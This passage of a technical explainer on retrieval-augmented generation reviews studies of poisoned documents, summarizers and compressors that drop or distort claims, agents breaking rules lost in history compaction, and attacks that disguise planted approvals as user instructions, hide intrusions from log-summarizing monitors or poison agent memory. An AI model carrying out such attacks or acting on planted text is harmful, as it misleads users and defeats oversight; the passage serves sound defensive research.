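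A score of 0 means the two sides balance, and +1 means every answer supports the proposal. With two inserted documents per topic and Claude Opus 4.8 as the generator, the score was +0.12 when the documents supported the proposal and −0.13 when they opposed it. With seven documents, the scores were +0.37 and −0.33. Yang and colleagues report that seven documents are only 18.9% of a topic's documents on average, but they are enough to fill all five places in the prompt.

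Their remedy shows how much of the shift came from the cutoff. A small classifier sorted the retrieved documents by stance, and the software then reserved two places for each side and one for a neutral document. The collection, the question and the generator stayed the same. With seven inserted documents, the score moved from +0.37 to +0.15 when the documents pushed one way, and from −0.33 to +0.04 when they pushed the other. Adding an instruction to weigh both sides brought both scores to about +0.02. Without the reserved places, the instruction left them at +0.26 and −0.29, since it can't restore passages that the generator never received.

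Reserved places suit questions on which reasonable people disagree. They could do harm on a factual question, because giving each side equal space would guarantee the Madrid passage a place next to the encyclopedia.

A few documents can also influence answers to many related questions. In *DiscourseFlip*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted documents for questions around a central topic instead of targeting the topic itself. The attack needed about 7 documents per 100 questions, and the researchers tuned them on stand-in models without access to the target's retriever or generator. In a user study, 51% of participants moved toward the intended opinion.

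### Beyond one shop and one model

Yin and colleagues' main finding, that an attack can succeed at one stage and still fail to affect the answer, probably holds well beyond their own tests. Nie and colleagues found the same with factual questions, six generators and a different type of reranker. Yin and colleagues' exact rates are much less likely to transfer. They chose Qwen3-8B partly because it is highly vulnerable to these attacks, and the text they optimized for that model passed through it at two stages. A pipeline with a different model at each stage could block more of that text.

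The researchers didn't repeat the tests with other models because each model ranks different products sixth and tenth, so the attacked products would differ between models. The opposite position preferences were therefore observed with only one model, one reranking method and one kind of text. They are a good reason to test both stages of another system, but not enough evidence to predict which positions it will favor.

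Product search also differs from factual question answering because the attacker only needs a place among three recommendations, and the model seldom has a firm closed-book answer to which coffee machine is best. The false claim about Madrid has to override a fact that the model can almost certainly produce without retrieved text. But the products in the test had only titles and short descriptions. A real shop can also rank by customer ratings and sales, which a seller can't change by editing a description. Yin and colleagues also left out steps such as query rewriting and personalized retrieval, which could make attacks stronger or weaker.

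The evidence on displacement covers more models. Wu and Saxena found similar shifts in three generators. Yang and colleagues found them in Claude Opus 4.8 and in four models from other companies, although Gemma 4's answers hardly shifted when the inserted documents opposed the proposal. Both studies used contested questions and passed the retriever's top five results straight to the generator. A reranker that scores only relevance would be unlikely to remove a true, well-written, one-sided passage, but neither study included a reranker in its main test.

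## How summarizers and other rewriting steps decide what the model reads

Many systems rewrite the passages that make the cutoff before passing them to the generator, usually because long prompts are slow and expensive to process. If the rewriter drops a claim, the generator can't use it, however high the passage ranked.

### What each kind of rewriting can do to a claim

Suppose passages A, B and D make the cutoff in the Eiffel Tower example. The outputs below are invented, but each is consistent with how that kind of rewriting works.

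| Kind of rewriting | What the generator might receive | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting sentences | The Eiffel Tower stands in the center of Madrid, Spain. | The step copied one sentence exactly and dropped the two that contradict it. |
| Deleting tokens | Eiffel Tower Champ de Mars. Eiffel Tower center Madrid. | "Paris" disappeared and "Madrid" stayed. |
| Summarizing | The Eiffel Tower, which opened for the World's Fair of 1889, stands in Madrid. | The summary merged a true source with a false one and named neither. |
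| Summarizing to answer the question | Madrid. | The rewriter chose the answer. |
| Replacing text with metadata | Eiffel Tower. Madrid's best landmarks. World's Fair of 1889. | Only the titles remain, and the only city in them is Madrid. |

A rewriter can also make a true sentence false by dropping a qualification. Passage E says that a half-size replica of the Eiffel Tower stands in Las Vegas. If a rewriter drops "half-size replica of", the sentence says that the tower itself stands there. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) describes a subtler case, in which a summary changes a research result from the past tense to the present. The past tense limits the result to one sample, so the summary makes a broader claim than the original.

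Token deletion carries a particular risk for well-known facts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CompressionAttack*, explain that some popular compressors delete the tokens that a language model finds easiest to predict, because predictable words seem to add little. A common measure of what a token adds is

information(x) = −log₂ p(x | the text before x)

If a model gives "Paris" a 90% probability at the end of passage A, the word carries 0.15 bits. If it gives "Madrid" a 0.1% probability in passage B, that word carries about 10 bits. A compressor that strictly deleted the words with the fewest bits first would delete the true city before the false one. This follows from the formula and is not a measured result, and compressors that use a trained importance score may behave differently.

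*KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures what rewriters lose. The researchers checked the compressed text itself, because a generator can answer correctly from memory even after the rewriter has dropped the evidence. Their 4,102 cases cover three problems. In the first, a name could refer to two different things, and the rewriter should keep the facts about both. In the second, a claim holds only under a stated condition. In the third, several views answer the question, but some appear in only one sentence while others get long support. The table shows how often each rewriter kept the necessary information.

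| Rewriter | Both meanings of a name | The condition | Every view, science | Every view, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXIT (extracts sentences) | 41.9% | 25.1% | 10.5% | 7.6% |
| BRIEF-Pro (writes summaries) | 0.3% | 61.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43.7% | 50.1% | 60.3% | 22.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.1% | 83.5% | 45.5% | 65.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71.2% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 65.8% |

The prompts for the three general models described the exact problem to avoid and included examples, and the source texts averaged only about 3,100 tokens, so an ordinary request for a summary would probably lose more. Raising the length limit from half the default to double increased the share of cases with nothing missing by 32.8 points for the three strongest models, but by only 3.9 points for the three weakest.

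In the cases about names and views where EXIT and BRIEF-Pro both lost evidence, EXIT usually kept incomplete evidence for several sides, while BRIEF-Pro usually kept evidence for only one. For the traveler, an extract might therefore still show that the sources disagree, while a summary might present Madrid as undisputed. A summary that dropped only passage B would fix the problem, but a request for brevity doesn't favor the true side.

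Rewriters also have a positional bias. When Man and colleagues put two equally important lines of evidence in different orders, three models kept the earlier one more often in eight of nine comparisons, by 2.5 to 10.6 points. Reordering the text before the rewriter runs can therefore affect which claims it keeps, even though the generator never receives the text in its original order.

### When the rewriter states the answer

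A summary written for a particular question often contains the answer. Li, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, tested how much the model that answers the question depends on the answer being there. They used questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, which require facts from several documents. The supplied passages always included the necessary ones, so rewriting couldn't make up for poor retrieval. One model rewrote the passages and another answered from the rewritten text. About 80% of the rewritten texts contained the correct answer word for word.

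They scored answers with F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the expected one:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the expected answer, and R is the share of expected words that the model produced. If the expected answer is "Paris", the answer "Paris France" has a P of 1/2 and an R of 1, so it scores 0.67, or 67 points.

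The researchers then edited the rewritten texts in four ways and had the generator answer again:

- **Remove:** they replaced every occurrence of the correct answer with a placeholder.
- **Placebo:** they replaced a random stretch of other text, with the same number of words, with the same placeholder.
- **Insert at the start:** they put the correct answer, introduced as a note, in front of a text that lacked it.
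- **Insert in the middle:** they put the correct answer alone between two sentences halfway through such a text.

They ran the edits with three rewriting arrangements. In the first, the rewriter came from the same model family as the generator. In the second, DeepSeek-V3 did the rewriting. In the third, DeepSeek-V3 checked the first rewriter's text and could revise it. The table compares the gain from rewriting in the first arrangement with the loss from removing the answer in all three, after subtracting the placebo's effect.

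| Generator and questions | F1 gain from rewriting | Extra F1 loss when the answer is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 27.2 | 28.2 to 32.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 38.7 | 30.7 to 33.3 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, HotpotQA | 7.8 | 41.0 to 49.1 |
| GLM-4.7, HotpotQA | −1.6 | 49.4 to 64.1 |

Removing the answer lowered F1 by 28 to 64 points more than the placebo did. The placebo comparison matters because the choice of placeholder can itself change the score. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 4.1 points higher when the usual mask replaced the answer than it did on the original passages, but 3.3 to 7.8 points lower with four other placeholders.

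Li and colleagues conclude that most of the gain from rewriting depends on the answer appearing in the new text. The GLM-4.7 results complicate this conclusion, because that model gained nothing from rewriting yet lost the most when the answer was removed from the new text. The loss therefore shows how much a generator needs the answer in its input, not how much the rewriter improved on the original passages. The comparison covered only cases where the original passages also contained the answer, and the researchers didn't try removing it from those passages.

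Their case is stronger for the small Qwen model. On HotpotQA questions where the rewritten text contained the answer, it scored 23.9 with the original passages and 54.4 with the rewritten ones. Replacing the answer in the rewritten text with a placeholder lowered the score to between 15 and 20, depending on the placeholder. Since the original passages usually contained the answer too, the rewriter seems to have helped by making it easier to find. Larger models gained less from rewriting. A similar method raised the HotpotQA score by 21.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and by 1.0 point for the 72-billion-parameter one.

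Rewriters included the answer in their texts largely because they were given the question. When the researchers hid the question from one rewriter, the share of its HotpotQA texts that contained the answer fell from 79.3% to 49.8%, and the texts became almost four times as long. With the question provided, 20% of this rewriter's texts and 39% of a larger one's contained the answer and were under 50 tokens long, but no texts met both conditions when the question was hidden. In those short texts, the rewriter had more or less answered the question before passing them to the generator.

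Inserting a correct answer had a smaller effect than removing one. Inserting it at the start of the text raised F1 by 0.7 to 9.7 points in 10 of 12 runs. Inserting it in the middle lowered F1 in 9 of 12, with changes ranging from −13.3 to +5.5 points. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to position, but the wording also differed, because only the answer at the start was introduced as a note. Many of the texts without an answer were also for yes-or-no questions (252 of 363 in one HotpotQA run), so these results may not show the effect of inserting a name such as "Madrid".

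None of these edits inserted a wrong answer, so we can only infer what would happen if one did. If the rewriter states that the tower is in Madrid and leaves out A and D, the generator has one candidate answer and no contradicting passage. The removal results suggest that the generator would often repeat that answer, because generators relied heavily on finding an answer in the text. The insertion results support this less strongly, because inserting even a correct answer helped only modestly. For a landmark this famous, the generator might also give its closed-book answer instead. Experiments that falsify passages after retrieval test the question more directly.

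By the same inference, if a rewriter settles the disagreement between Paris and Madrid, the earlier biases involving passage order, number of copies and source names can affect the answer only through the rewriter. The text passed to the generator may not show that the passages disagreed.

### The text examined may not be the text read

Suppose a filter looks for suspicious wording in passages A, B and D and finds none. A summarizer then writes that the tower opened in 1889 and stands in Madrid. The generator reads this summary, which the filter never checked. Moving the filter after the summarizer would let it check the summary, but by then the contradiction between the passages may be gone, along with the names of their sources. Comparing the text before and after rewriting requires keeping both versions.

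Scores have the same problem. If the reranker runs first, passage A's relevance score of 9 applies to the encyclopedia's sentence, not to a summary that includes it. LlamaIndex's sentence-window step is a mild example, since the retriever scores one sentence and the generator receives up to eleven. If the rewriter runs first, the reranker scores the rewritten text, and a blunt summary containing "Madrid" might score as more relevant than a careful passage about the Champ de Mars. A rewriter that summarizes all five passages together before the cutoff can also bring in the Las Vegas replica from passage E, which a cutoff of three would have removed.

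Adding a verifier after the rewriter doesn't solve this if the verifier can also change the text. Li and colleagues tested a verifier that compared the rewritten text with its sources and deleted or revised unsupported claims. It lowered F1 from 49.9 to 44.0 with a Qwen 2.5 generator but raised it from 48.0 to 57.8 with a Qwen3.5 generator. In a further test with Qwen 2.5, a verifier that labeled each sentence as supported or unsupported but left the wording unchanged avoided most of the loss. A version that put warnings in front of doubtful claims did worst with both generators. All of these verifiers compare the summary with its sources, so they would accept "Madrid", which passage B supports.

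### Summaries of an agent's history

An agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or an email program. Each step adds to its history, and when the history gets too long, the software shortens it. Developers call this compaction. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes the main methods. Truncation deletes the oldest messages. Clearing tool results replaces old search results and file contents with a short placeholder. In summarizing, a language model writes a shorter account of the history. Some systems clear the tool results first and summarize the rest, so the summarizer never reads the cleared results and can't preserve them.

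Compaction is common in long sessions. Satish and colleagues cite data from 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions, where sessions that needed compaction accounted for 44.2% of all tokens and the median compaction removed 72.8% of the context. In their own tests with Qwen3.5 35B on a set of software problems, clearing tool results cut token use to 57% of the original and left the success rate almost unchanged, while summarizing cut token use to 59% and lowered the success rate by 11 points. On a second set of tasks, 11 of 12 methods lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 points.

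Deleting individual tokens works especially badly for agents. *AGORA* (2026) found that performance collapsed in all 17 settings tested, because the compressors removed the predictable identifiers, brackets and verbs that make up a valid command. *Control Under Compression* (2026) found that a general token compressor did not reliably preserve the format agents need to use their tools.

A summary can also drop a rule. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a rule early in a session, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. Seven models never broke the rule while it was visible in the full history. After the history was shortened once, they broke it in 30% of runs. When given no rule, they took the same action in 47%. An AI judge checked whether the rule was still in the shortened histories of five models. The agents broke the rule in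 38% of the runs where it was missing and in none where it was still there.

To separate the summarizer's influence from the agent's, Chen had three models write summaries, then gave each model's summaries to all three models, acting as agents. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
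| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Both the summarizer and the agent affect how often the rule is broken, though Chen concludes that behavior follows the summarizer and not the agent. The summarizer's effect is well supported. With GLM's summaries, no agent broke the rule in more than 13% of runs, while GLM itself broke it in 53% of runs when it worked from another model's summary. But the agent matters too, because with DeepSeek's summaries one agent broke the rule in 93% of runs and another in 33%. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, so a single run shifts it by almost 7 points.

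A further test on GLM supports the idea that the missing rule caused the violations. GLM broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never when the rule was restored to the same summary. As Chen lowered the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 points, compared with 6 for general safety norms, which models often follow without a reminder. Chen also found that someone who controls only a document or tool output that the agent reads can make the summarizer more likely to drop a rule.

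Recent events can lose influence even when a summary mentions them. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, compared an agent's likely next actions under different versions of its history. The tasks used simulated apps, and MiniMax-M3 was both the agent and the summarizer. At each decision, the researchers sampled 24 possible actions and measured how far their distribution differed from the one with the full history. They used total variation distance, corrected for sampling noise:

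distance(p, q) = ½ Σ_a |p(a) − q(a)|

Here p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities of action a with the two histories. A distance of 0 means the same behavior, and 1 means no overlap. The distance was 0.149 with an older summary followed by the latest events in full, 0.233 with the latest events folded into an updated summary, and 0.289 with those events left out. Folding the latest events into the summary was therefore closer in effect to omitting them than to keeping them in full.

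For a travel assistant, the latest event might be a message from the traveler saying, "I meant Paris, not Madrid." Even if a summary records this correction, an agent reading it could be more likely to continue with the Madrid booking than one reading the full conversation. Min and colleagues don't separate the possible causes, which include missing details, a distorted account of progress, and the agent's poor use of information the summary kept.

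They also let the agent continue from 590 points where compaction had occurred, with and without the new summary. With the summary, the agent took more actions that failed or were blocked, and it repeated more of its earlier steps. Deleting the oldest messages worked as well as summarizing or slightly better at three of the four context limits they describe. At the tightest limit, however, the success rate was 72.8% with summarizing and 42.2% with deletion. These apps let the agent look up lost information again, so deletion would probably do worse in tasks where a fact appears only once.

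Summaries can also attribute text to the wrong source. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) reports that some coding agents convert the conversation to plain text before summarizing it, so a document's text can pass for the user's words. In tests of five such agents' summarizing components, the summary presented a planted approval as the user's instruction 87% to 100% of the time. This never happened in four agents that store each message's sender in a separate field. In a live test of one product, the agent ran the attacker's command about half the time when the page contained a planted approval, and never when it didn't.

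A permission check that reads the summary inherits the summary's errors. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tested a defense that decides what an agent may do based on the user's request. When a small model wrote the summary, attacks that the defense had blocked before compaction succeeded afterward about as often as with no defense. The paper's proposed fix lets the agent read the summary but gives the permission check the user's original messages. With this fix, no attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked runs. Checking what the user allowed therefore requires the original text, while checking for false or harmful content requires the final version as well.

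### Attacks aimed at the rewriter

An outsider can also write text that makes a rewriter fail. In *CompressionAttack*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues made small edits to documents to change which words a compressor deletes. For compressors that output ordinary text, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on product recommendations and 68% on question answering. Each recommendation prompt described five products. The best earlier methods reached 41% and 24% on the same two tasks. Existing defenses detected fewer than 10% of the attacks.

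In the product task, the attacker tried to change which product the model preferred, while in the question task it was enough to spoil the answer, for instance by making the model reply that the information was missing. In one version of the product attack, the attacker edits a rival's description so that the compressor deletes the rival's best features. An ordinary seller or the travel blog's owner couldn't make those edits.

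A later version of the paper, *When Compression Becomes an Attack Surface* (2025), describes an attacker who edits only untrusted text. If that text shares a length limit with trusted text, the edits can make the compressor discard important evidence or safety instructions. The attack's average success rate across three tasks and six compressors was 71%, compared with 21% for the strongest alternative. The edits don't need to remain after compression, so the final prompt may contain no trace of them. In the Eiffel Tower example, the blog's text could in principle push the encyclopedia's sentence out of the compressed prompt without leaving anything suspicious there.

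Attacks on summarizers can be just as hard to spot. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested models that summarize security logs, which can include text written by an attacker. One class of attack succeeded in 96% of cases against simple defenses and in 38% when the model had to choose from fixed output templates. With the simple defenses, the summaries left out the attack, described it in milder terms or concluded that no action was necessary. They almost never called the activity harmless outright, so a monitor that looked only for a "harmless" label would have missed nearly all of them.

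Repetition can also influence a summary. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes attacks that repeat a claim, word for word or in paraphrase, so that compaction treats it as important and saves it in the agent's long-term memory. Several copies of the Madrid claim could then become one line in a stored note, and in later sessions the agent could not tell that the copies came from the same blog.

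Publishers may use similar techniques to protect their work. *Out of Sight* (2026) proposes altering web pages so they look almost unchanged to people but produce unreliable text when an AI crawler compresses them. A legitimate assistant summarizing such a page for a traveler could make the same errors.

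## What a model does with a passage altered after retrieval

After retrieval, a faulty rewriter can accidentally change "Paris" to "Madrid" in a passage, or an intruder between the retriever and the prompt can change it deliberately. Because the passage has already been retrieved, the false sentence does not have to rank well to reach the prompt. The answer then depends on the generator, its instructions and the rest of the prompt. Two experiments from the autumn of 2026 isolate this step. *RAG-Stress* covers fifteen systems and changes one assertion at a time, while *In RAG We Trust?* covers one small model and alters up to three passages.

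### One false assertion under two instructions

Zhou and colleagues took their questions from three public datasets and chose wrong answers of the same type as the correct one, such as one city in place of another. They switched off live search, so each system had to answer from the text supplied. Their misleading rate covers only questions that the model had already answered correctly without any supplied text.

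Each system answered under two instructions. The strict one told the model to treat the documents as "the primary source of truth" and to answer even if the documents seemed mistaken. The permissive one told it to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflicted with well-known facts. The table shows the misleading rate for some of the systems on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, when the false answer was near the start of the passage.

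| System | Strict | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.1% | 6.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 18.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| HY4-Preview | 30.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.9% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0% | 23.2% |
| REDSearcher (search agent) | 44.3% | 32.4% |
| Search-R1 (search agent) | 51.5% | 40.0% |

The strict instruction raised the rate for all fifteen systems on all three question sets, by 10.9 to 13.5 points on average, as expected from an instruction that calls for this behavior. But neither instruction fully determined the answers. GPT-5.6 gave the foil about one time in five when told to trust the documents and about one time in thirteen when free to overrule them.

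Each model's rate covers only the questions it got right closed-book, so the rates alone don't show how many right answers each model loses. On 1,000 English medical exam questions, GPT-5.6 got 912 right closed-book, then gave the foil on 21.4% of those under the strict instruction, losing about 195 right answers. Llama 3 8B got 583 right and gave the foil on 41.7% of those, losing about 243. Llama's rate is nearly twice as high, but it lost only about 25% more answers because it had fewer right ones to begin with.

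Zhou and colleagues also moved the false answer to the beginning, middle or end of its passage while keeping the documents in the same order, so they measured the effect of the answer's position within a passage, not the order of the passages. On TriviaQA under the strict instruction, the average rate was 37.0% with the answer at the end, 31.4% at the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. GPT-5.6's rate varied only from 19.9% to 20.7% in that setting. In a closer check of two models, only the end position differed clearly from the others, and only under the strict instruction.

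Software made the edits, so some could have been clumsy. Six people checked 1,000 of them and found that 88.1% met every criterion, including that the new text supported the foil. Excluding the failed edits widened the gap between the instructions from 12.3 to 12.8 points.

### What the strict instruction gains

Trusting the documents should help when the model's own answer is wrong. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues separately tested compressed versions of two 8B models on 500 trivia questions, including those the models had answered incorrectly without documents.

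| Model | Instruction | Known answer replaced by the foil | Unknown answer corrected by a true passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Permissive | 50.5% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Strict | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Permissive | 54.2% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Strict | 63.8% | 73.0% |

The strict instruction did more harm and did not measurably increase corrections. The main experiment also suggests that it has little benefit, since the seven large models that the researchers used through online services were about equally accurate under both instructions when the passages were unaltered.

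The rates in this smaller test are much higher than those for the same two models in the main test. Llama's strict rate was 64.5%, compared with an average of 38.3% in the main test. The questions, the surrounding passages and the compression may all have contributed. The gap between the instructions was similar in the two tests, at 14.0 points in this one and 12.3 in the main one, so it is a better guide to another system than any single misleading rate. With unaltered passages, the models gave the designated foil at most 0.3% of the time, so they would rarely have named it without the alteration.

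### Why trained search agents repeat the foil more often

A search agent decides what to look up and when to stop. The four agents in *RAG-Stress* learned to do this through reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for good results. Under the permissive instruction, they had an average misleading rate of 36.9% on TriviaQA when the answer was near the start, compared with 22.9% for four ordinary open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

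Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, offer a partial explanation. The usual reward is 1 for an answer that matches the expected one and 0 for anything else, so a refusal earns no more than a wrong answer. If a wrong answer instead cost λ points and a refusal cost nothing, an agent that is right with probability p would expect to earn

p − (1 − p)λ

for answering. Answering then pays only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the agent should be more than 50% sure. With λ = 0, as in the usual reward, any guess with some chance of being right beats a refusal. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B this way, the share of questions on which it declined to answer after they had deleted the evidence fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

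The training questions also came with honest documents, so the agent never had to learn that a passage could state a wrong answer. In tests with planted false claims, Search-R1 switched to the false answer four to five points more often than the model it was trained from. The gap between the two groups in *RAG-Stress* was much larger, at 14 points. The measures differ, but reward training probably isn't the whole cause of that larger gap. Zhou and colleagues also warn that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward training, since the systems differ in other ways.

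Training that teaches a model to use retrieved text may have a similar effect without any such reward. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes a model that had access to retrieved text during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. It did worse than ordinary models when answering without supplied text, but it followed supplied evidence more closely, especially when the evidence was false. One test used a text that gave Albert Einstein's birth year as 1889 instead of 1879.

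### From zero to three altered passages

Fasolino's intruder can rewrite any of the three passages before the generator reads them. In the Eiffel Tower example, the intruder could change A and D to agree with B, so that no passage names Paris.

Fasolino's software swapped a name, changed a number or inserted a negation, but only where it found something to change. When set to change a number in all three passages, it succeeded in only 6% of runs. He therefore sorted the runs by how many passages the software had actually altered.

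| Passages altered | Right answer lost | 95% interval | Declined to answer | Repeated an altered value | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0–1.3 | 31.3% | 0.0% | 418 |
| One | 35.7% | 25.0–47.6 | 34.8% | 10.8% | 511 |
| Two | 54.0% | 40.1–66.5 | 46.0% | 23.5% | 289 |
| Three | 72.0% | 51.5–92.0 | 62.9% | 15.2% | 105 |

The second column shows the wrong-answer rate for only the runs in which the model had been right with clean passages. The columns for refusals and repeated values cover every run in the row. In the top row, the software tried to edit the text but found nothing to change, so the model read clean text under otherwise equal conditions.

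Fasolino also ran 147 pairs of identical prompts. The two answers matched word for word in only 88.4% of pairs, but one set had 115 correct answers and the other had 114, so random variation in the model's wording can't explain the losses in the table.

The increase from row to row is harder to interpret as the effect of each further passage, because the rows contain different mixtures of questions. A passage full of names and numbers is easier to edit than a vague one. The model declined to answer in 31.3% of the runs in the top row but in 12.2% of the ordinary clean runs, which suggests that the top row has a larger share of questions with uninformative passages. The losses themselves are well established, because every altered run has a clean counterpart.

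The results replace an earlier version that contained a programming error. It calculated the number of passages to alter as

m = max(1, ⌊kp⌋)

where k is the number of passages and p the intended share. This can never be zero, so the supposedly clean baseline had one altered passage in it. Some of its answers gave this away, including "The context states the Eiffel Tower is located in Madrid, Germany".

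Fasolino withdrew that baseline and the main reported result, a fall in correct answers from 77.9% to 43.5%. He also withdrew a ranking of the three kinds of edit, because the new data don't show a clear difference between their wrong-answer rates. A fourth claim, that unsupported statements became rarer under attack, failed because the measure had counted every refusal as supported, and refusals had increased.

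The new figures still come from one compressed 8B model, one retriever and 37 distinct questions. Fasolino wrote ten of the indexed passages himself, and nobody checked the automatic scoring by hand. The interval around the 72% figure for three altered passages runs from about 50% to more than 90%, so that figure is a rough estimate even for this one system.

### A refusal does not mean that the model rejected the false text

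With three altered passages, the model declined to answer far more often than it repeated a false value. But in 57.6% of the answers that repeated an altered value, the model also declined to commit. It quoted the false value and then said that the context was insufficient. Declining is therefore not a reliable sign that the model noticed something wrong. It can also still expose the reader to the false value, as when a traveler reads that the context places the tower in Madrid but that there isn't enough information to be sure.

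Refusals also don't specifically indicate tampering, because the same model declined to answer whenever its passages were true but irrelevant. Fasolino had earlier proposed refusals as an easy warning signal, but now considers that signal weaker.

He suggests that adoption falls from 23.5% to 15.2% at three altered passages because the model refuses to answer more often. The mixture of edits probably contributes too. Based on his success rates, a little over half of the runs with three altered passages used negations, which the model almost never repeated. Across all runs, adoption was 15.2% for swapped names, 15.2% for changed numbers and 1.1% for negations. The figure for negations is a lower bound because the scoring looks for an explicit negative word and misses answers that reverse the fact without one.

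The option to refuse also makes the two main experiments hard to compare. Fasolino's wrong-answer rate with one altered passage is 35.7%, close to Llama 3 8B's misleading rate of 35.0% in the table above. But Fasolino's rate includes every right answer that turned into a refusal, while the misleading rate counts only answers that gave the foil. Fasolino instructed the model to say "Not enough information" when the context fell short, whereas Zhou and colleagues' strict prompt required a short answer regardless.

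Refusals may also depend on how clumsy the edit is. If a simple swap in passage A put the Champ de Mars in Madrid, a model that knows it is in Paris might hesitate. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search tools of 12 agent systems with a language model that wrote one document per query, true or false as the test required. SpiqaDR, a small agent for scientific questions, declined to answer 38.0% of the time when the documents were irrelevant but only 15.2% when they were relevant and false. For another agent, DR-Tulu, wrong answers rose from 33.8% with irrelevant documents to 59.1% with false ones. Fluent false documents seem to make agents less likely to refuse.

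In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) compared light edits with complete rewriting. They gave models health questions, each paired with one document, and recorded how often the answers agreed with the medical evidence. The table shows GPT-5's results on neutrally worded questions.

| Document supplied | General health | COVID-19 |
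|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.3% |
| Helpful web page | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Harmful web page | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| Helpful page with its facts inverted | 37.1% | 82.9% |
| False document written from scratch | 2.6% | 31.1% |

An intruder who can alter text after retrieval can either edit a passage or replace it. The fourth row is closest to editing, and the fifth to replacement. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 resisted better on COVID-19 because its training had concentrated on that subject. With only 27 general questions and 22 on COVID-19, the figures for answers given without a document are imprecise, but the collapse in the last row is far too large for that to matter.

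### Why "answer only from the context" gives altered text so much power

In Kawada and Kellis's equation for conflicts between memory and evidence, the weight w determines how much of its earlier confidence the model keeps. Telling the model to use only the context amounts to telling it to set w to zero. If it complies, the passages no longer have to overcome its earlier odds of 1,000 to 1 for Paris. If they all give Madrid as the answer, nothing the model is allowed to use contradicts them.

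Fasolino's model came close to this extreme, as its refusals with irrelevant passages show. He concludes that altered text doesn't override what such a model learned in training, because the instruction has already excluded that knowledge. The results for GPT-5.6 show that larger models don't always reach this extreme, although Zhou and colleagues' strict wording made the documents the "primary" source rather than the only one.

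Developers have good reasons for the instruction. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* page recommends telling Claude to use only the supplied documents, not its general knowledge, to help prevent invented claims. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* has a sample instruction that makes the context "the absolute limit of truth", for settings that don't match the real world. A hotel's assistant should quote the hotel's own cancellation rules, which no model learned in training. If a museum changed its opening hours last week, the model's memory is out of date. On a disputed question, an operator may want answers based on the chosen documents rather than on a view the model picked up in training.

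*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, news and sports records, using a prompt based on those in LangChain and LlamaIndex. When only the document was right, GPT-4o followed it 90.3% of the time and Claude Opus 90.1%. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o followed the false document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. Both models are old, but their results show that a model can follow true corrections without following false ones as often.

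The models in *ClashEval* rejected a false value mainly when it was far from their own answer or when their confidence in that answer was high. For the maximum daily dose of a sedating drug, the reference page gave 30 milligrams, and GPT-4o answered 20 without the page. It accepted an altered page that gave 45 milligrams but answered 20 when the page gave 300. An intruder who wanted to do harm unnoticed would therefore choose 45, and instructing the model to use its own judgment would offer little protection.

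A model's memory would help even less with facts it has never seen. Rousseau and colleagues found that when every document was false, GPT-5-mini at its medium reasoning setting still answered 60% of HotpotQA questions correctly. The answers are in Wikipedia, and the model evidently remembered many of them. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions models can rarely answer without documents, accuracy fell almost to zero for nearly every system.

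For well-known facts, the permissive instruction seems the better default, because it reduced the damage from false text and had no measurable downside in the trivia tests. Those tests didn't separately examine facts that had changed since a model's training, where a permissive instruction could lead it to give an outdated answer. An assistant could let the model use its own knowledge for public facts but require it to rely on the documents for bookings, prices and rules. That would give some protection against the Madrid edit, but none against a changed cancellation deadline.

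## Detecting order effects by reshuffling the passages

An operator can check whether an answer depended on the order of the passages by giving the generator the same passages in other orders and comparing the answers. This requires neither the correct answer nor access to the model's internals, so it works on live questions and commercial models.

1. Save the question, the instruction and the passages exactly as the generator received them, including any source names.
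2. Run the generator several times on the original order.
3. Shuffle the passages at random, change nothing else, and run the generator again. Repeat with as many orders as the budget allows.
4. Reduce each answer to its content, such as "Paris", "Madrid" or a refusal.
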